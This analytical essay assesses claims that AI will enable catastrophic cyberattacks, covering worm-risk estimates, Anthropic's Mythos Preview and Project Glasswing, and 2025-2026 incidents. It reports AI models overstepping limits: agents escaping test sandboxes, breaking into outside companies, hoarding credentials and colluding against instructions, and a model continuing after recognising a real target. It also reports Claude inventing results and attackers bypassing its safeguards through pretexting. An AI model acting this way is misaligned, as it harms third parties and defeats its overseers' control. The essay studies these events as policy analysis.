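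Attackers have sped up much more. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a patched program can see where the flaw was. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, and it produced demonstration exploits for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. PauseAI is right that repair takes far longer than attack.

This speed also makes the head start in the example less useful. If the maker releases its patch on day 14 and an attacker's AI turns it into an exploit within an hour, attacks can begin while nearly every machine is still exposed. The 90-day head start then protects users only during the two weeks spent writing the patch. A long head start protects people only if attackers can't get a model that is good at turning patches into exploits, or if updates install automatically and almost immediately.

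### One flaw or all of them

PauseAI's point that attackers need one flaw while defenders must find them all fairly describes a break-in at a single company, but not the virus in PauseAI's worst case, which infects every kind of computer. EternalBlue gave complete control of a machine by itself, but modern systems isolate programs from one another, so an attacker would now probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do the same. The virus would need such a chain for every operating system, and a way to spread between machines without alerting software that monitors for unusual traffic. If defenders fix any one flaw in a chain, that chain stops working until the attacker finds a replacement.

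But a worm doesn't have to infect everything to be a disaster. WannaCry worked on only about a fifth of the world's computers. Halstead and Righetti mention other possible designs, such as a worm that combines many weaker exploits of badly defended software, or one that rewrites its own code as it spreads.

Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws, and they might eventually run out of flaws to find. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made the best-known version of this argument in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They concluded that more investment in finding flaws helps attackers at first, when both sides find few of them, but helps defenders once both sides find most of them.

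Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently. The dangerous flaws are those that only the attackers find. Their number rises and then falls as both sides improve: about 9 if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which lowers these numbers further.

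PauseAI's point still partly holds, because even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, attackers have a 63% chance of finding at least one that defenders miss. People also keep writing new software with new flaws, although its makers can search it with AI before anyone else sees it. Halstead and Righetti expect that advantage to take effect 6 to 12 months after a capable model appears, as tested software replaces old software. For roughly the first three months, they expect attackers to gain more than defenders.

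Finding a flaw also does little to protect organisations that are slow to install the patch. Joshua Saxe, former technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that AI can ultimately leave defenders much better off, but that their resources vary widely. A large bank may have hundreds of security staff, while a regional group of hospitals may have two IT workers, one of whom has learned some security. Automatic updates would help those hospitals more than finding another thousand flaws.

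### GovAI's estimate of the risk from worms

Halstead and Righetti have made the most careful attempt to quantify the danger. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a data-destroying worm in a given year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. Then they combine the classes. If one class had a 10% chance of attacking and another had 20%, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. They multiply the combined chance by the likely damage from an attack to get the expected damage per year.

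Halstead and Righetti compare the AI of 2025 with a hypothetical model that has no safeguards, can be downloaded by anyone, and enables a quarter of professional hackers working alone to develop elite exploits within three months. They estimate that such a model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, not counting any benefit to defenders.

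They also surveyed 8 security experts and 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. With the hypothetical model available, the median expert estimated a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster's estimate was 15%, three times as high as without the model.

Halstead and Righetti describe these figures as a guide to orders of magnitude. They chose experts who were easy to reach, and only four of them answered the second round of questions. Estimates also differed widely. For example, Halstead and Righetti put the yearly chance that any skilled criminal or terrorist group would want to release such a worm at 4%, while the median superforecaster put it at 90%.

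The model may understate the danger from individuals, because it treats every member of a class as equally capable. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers could write elite exploits and only 1% of those could build the rest of a worm, 25 people could still build a complete worm. Halstead and Righetti say that, in hindsight, they would have included the number of attackers separately.

The survey also covered two policies that resemble PauseAI's fallback remedies. Most respondents expected some benefit from keeping the model on company servers with safeguards, and from giving defenders access to it four months before its public release. But several doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought the public release would cancel most of the benefit.

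The median superforecaster expected a model like the hypothetical one around 2030, and the median expert expected it about two years later. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview existed. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, and say it is hard to rule out that a freely available model as good as Mythos would already qualify.

### From outage to social collapse

All these estimates are for economic damage, and even the worst of the worms above would cost the world less than an ordinary recession. For an outage to cause hunger, much more would have to go wrong. The attack would have to stop the computers that shops, warehouses, banks and power companies rely on, across many companies at once, for longer than stocks of food and fuel last. People would have to be unable to get by with cash, paper orders and manual controls, and technicians unable to rebuild the systems,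 perhaps because the worm had destroyed the backups or kept reinfecting repaired machines. The attack would also have to hit most places at once, because unaffected regions could send help.

The closest precedent is the NotPetya attack on Ukraine in 2017. According to a Ukrainian official, it wiped a tenth of the country's computers, and half of those never recovered. In one group of hospitals, it encrypted virtually every Windows machine. Yet the finance minister estimated the cost at 0.5% of the country's annual output, and Ukraine kept functioning while fighting a war. The CrowdStrike failure hit far more machines, but it left their data intact, and most were running again within a week or so. Both cases suggest that collapse would take much more than a very large outage, though neither shows what would happen if a worm wiped a hundred times as many computers.

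Security specialists have been predicting a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s. Saxe told ChinaTalk that there is no single clear reason why it never came, and wondered why anyone had assumed hacking could do as much physical damage as weapons. Part of his explanation is that people can often still operate physical systems by hand. After Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine, the grid's operators switched to manual control and restored it within hours.

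Most capable attackers also have reasons to hold back. A worm can hit its creator's country or allies, as NotPetya did when it spread to Russian companies. Criminals want victims who can pay, and they want to avoid attention. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, hardly used it because it had become too notorious. Individuals and terrorists have fewer such reasons, so the danger depends heavily on how much AI can help them.

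Saxe doesn't think past attacks settle the question. States used to be limited in how many attacks they could run at once because they needed human operators, and AI agents could remove that limit. He asked what would have happened if Russia had cut the power in a hundred places at once during its invasion, and he thinks there is a substantial chance that such attacks could become decisive in war. Repairs would also take longer, because crews can't easily travel to substations and switch them by hand during an invasion.

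## AI hacking in the field since 2025

### Espionage with Claude, 2025

In July 2025, about 50 people from government, industry and universities met in Washington to discuss AI and cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals were making plenty of money from deceptive emails, stolen passwords and flaws that were already public, so they had little reason to build new tools. Several participants predicted nearly the opposite of what Meindertsma had, expecting AI to help defenders find and patch flaws so quickly that attackers would turn to tricking people instead.

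Two months later, Anthropic detected a campaign that looked like a much bigger advance. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got around Claude's safety training by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

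Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. They also relied mostly on existing open-source tools. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can replace a lot of skilled labour in an attack, but weak evidence that it can find zero-days in important software. Because the group was well funded and professional, the campaign is also weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

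### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

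The makers have patched all of these flaws, so they were almost certainly real. Anthropic thought AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is slightly less than Meindertsma predicted, but much closer to his prediction than anything GPT-4 could do.

Anthropic withheld the model because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

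The partners quickly found more flaws than many maintainers could deal with. A progress report from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the total at more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Some partners coped well, such as Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. But the maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

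Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard. These were the figures on 2 November, for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. This figure may be too low, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of them may be wrong. It may also overstate how well users are protected, because it counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have a fix, which many users may not have installed.

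Anthropic's early figures also made the flaws sound more serious than maintainers thought they were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also couldn't reconcile the 421 patched flaws on the dashboard at the time with the 202 in Anthropic's detailed list. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

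Even if half of the reports were unimportant, repair would still be far behind discovery. This supports the claim about slow repair, though Meindertsma worried about people who take weeks to install a patch, and the delay here comes earlier because thousands of these flaws have no patch yet. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. They used a new security tool from Anthropic and a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

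### PauseAI's reading of Mythos, and the replies

PauseAI responded within days with *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, which called Mythos Preview the first model that would pose "a credible risk of civilisational catastrophe" if Anthropic released it openly. In the worst case, attackers would freeze financial systems, wipe records, and disable hospitals and power grids. Much of the equipment in power and water systems is old, and PauseAI pointed out that some of it may never be patched.

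The article described Glasswing as "damage control for a crisis they manufactured". It said that a private company had decided by itself to build a system that could compromise the world's infrastructure, and was now choosing who could defend themselves against it. PauseAI accepted that a disaster might not be imminent while access to the model was restricted. But it doubted that Anthropic could keep it restricted, since the company had accidentally published part of Claude Code's source code in February.

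PauseAI exaggerated what the Linux flaws make possible. It wrote that they would let Mythos take complete control of a computer remotely, but Anthropic described an attacker who already had an ordinary user's access. A worm has to get in from outside, so the Linux flaws alone would not be enough for PauseAI's worst case. The article also does little to explain how a very bad attack would lead to the end of civilisation. Its main precedent is the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages on the US east coast.

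One reader who otherwise liked the article thought it was unfair about Glasswing. The reader argued that OpenAI and others would have built a model with the same abilities a few months later, so building it first and giving it only to vetted defenders probably prevented a lot of harm. The premise has held up well, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests that spring, and by July OpenAI had a model that could break into other companies by itself. But the argument defends Anthropic's choice only if nobody makes its rivals stop. PauseAI wants governments to stop all of them, and a common rule makes sense because each company expects the others to go ahead. The reader partly agreed, and added that Anthropic might still be acting irresponsibly by doing too little to end the race.

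Other critics thought Mythos was less special than Anthropic or PauseAI believed. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up Aisle claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that smaller models could do much of what Mythos did. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

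The best evidence for this view comes from curl, a widely used data transfer library that its maintainers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a big step forward in writing exploits, but that it was less clear how much better it was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published was 262% above its 2025 level, but those organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

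This is a mixed result for PauseAI. If older and smaller models can find many of the flaws, Mythos Preview was not such a clear threshold, and stopping the next model would leave much of the danger in place. But attackers would also have already had access to much of the ability, which makes the second claim, about cheap access, look stronger. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system, so Aisle's claim doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

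The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called for international institutions to deal with such systems. These institutions would address PauseAI's complaint that a private company is making the decisions, though they could impose much less than a pause.

### A zero-day in criminal hands

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case the group had seen of attackers with a zero-day exploit that they had probably developed with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it on many victims. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

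Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it inferred this from the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw let attackers who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login on a popular administration tool. It was much more limited than the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, which let WannaCry spread without a password.

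Still, this case nearly matches what Meindertsma described to Greenberg. Malicious people used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it before anyone could install a patch. Only the last step failed, because defenders found the exploit first. Google Threat Intelligence Group also described services that give attackers anonymous access to the best commercial models and help them evade usage limits, so criminals can use these models even if they never leak.

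### AI agents that broke out of tests

The incidents of summer 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when AI agents escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were mainly looking for ways to pass the test, a version of ExploitGym. They used zero-days and shared their discoveries with one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and their test scores did not improve.

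Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until four days later. Agents had also got unauthorised internet access in May. OpenAI tightened its security in early July after agents overloaded an internal system, but the agents found new ways out within days.

The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. They used only basic techniques. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real,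 while the newest one stopped.

A week later, Meta confirmed a similar case. One of its models had exploited a vulnerability after the testing firm Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps others manage vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the AI companies had not been monitoring such tests in real time.

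These cases bear on Meindertsma's other scenario, described in his Time article with Barten, in which an AI breaks into computers because it needs them for some goal of its own. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale, and some began collecting passwords and access that might help the group later, instead of working on their own tasks. But their goal was to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they were trying to take over the world's computers or harm anyone. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence, since its models were mostly doing what they had been told in what they thought was a simulation.

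The incidents also support his objection to relying on tests before release. He had worried about theft from a developer's servers, but testing itself can be dangerous. It is less clear whether this requires a pause. Anthropic thinks its own incidents were mainly operational failures, which better isolation and monitoring could prevent. That is plausible for Anthropic and Meta, where someone had left a connection open. It is less plausible for OpenAI, because the agents got around the first round of repairs.

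In *Into the endgame*, published in August, PauseAI's leader wrote that the companies' best AIs were "already superhuman at hacking" and that the next generation would probably bring a loss of control or a large-scale catastrophe. The leader called on employees of AI companies to quit and on researchers to abandon experimental work on making AI safe, arguing that only a coordinated pause could work. PauseAI wrote that OpenAI had resumed training the same AIs after its first repairs, whereas OpenAI says it resumed its cybersecurity tests. Neither of PauseAI's two articles mentions Meindertsma, so they are evidence of the group's position, not his.

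OpenAI agreed with part of this, calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying it expected other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Its answer was stricter isolation, more monitoring, and slowing the development of new capabilities "when needed". PauseAI's forecast about the next generation had not come true by early December. OpenAI's Astra models had arrived by then and no catastrophe on that scale had followed, though a few months is a short time to test the forecast.

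### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn, attackers' use of AI no longer seemed incremental. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI itself carried out part of the attack in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. These are counts of published reports, so some of the increase probably reflects greater interest in the subject. The AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases.

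The clearest evidence of cheap access to AI hacking came in October. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reported that a security researcher had watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reported that the hacker attacked over 1,200 websites, so roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, and that some break-ins cost about $50. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent had a far lower success rate against real websites in 2024.

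A cheap break-in does not mean that zero-days are cheap, because many websites have flaws that have been public for years. But a price of $50 is close enough to what Meindertsma imagined to matter for small companies. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) described hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency warned in November that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The attackers abused business procedures that the firms trusted, which is closer to the trickery that the experts in Washington had expected than to a virus that exploits many zero-days.

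More than 100 companies is a lot for one hacker, but WannaCry and NotPetya did far more harm without AI. So Meindertsma's claims about capability and cheap access have held up much better than the one about social collapse. Still, people who build the models have come to share the worry. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in November that rogue AI agents could take over the internet.

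### Remedies in practice

PauseAI dismissed Glasswing as damage control, which is odd because Glasswing closely resembles the group's own fallback remedy of repair before release. PauseAI could fairly answer that it wanted the law to require this, and only if governments rejected a ban, whereas Anthropic acted voluntarily and set its own terms.

The project has made a lot of software safer, but it also shows how hard it is to allow enough time for patching. Anthropic could decide when to release its own model but had no control over when other companies would catch up. By October, it was offering security professionals who passed its checks three levels of access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. Most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched.

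PauseAI's first remedy, a ban on training models that can find zero-days, would be hard to confine to hacking. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, regulators would have to limit how good models become at programming, one of the main things companies sell, because banning a narrow kind of training data would not prevent the dangerous ability.
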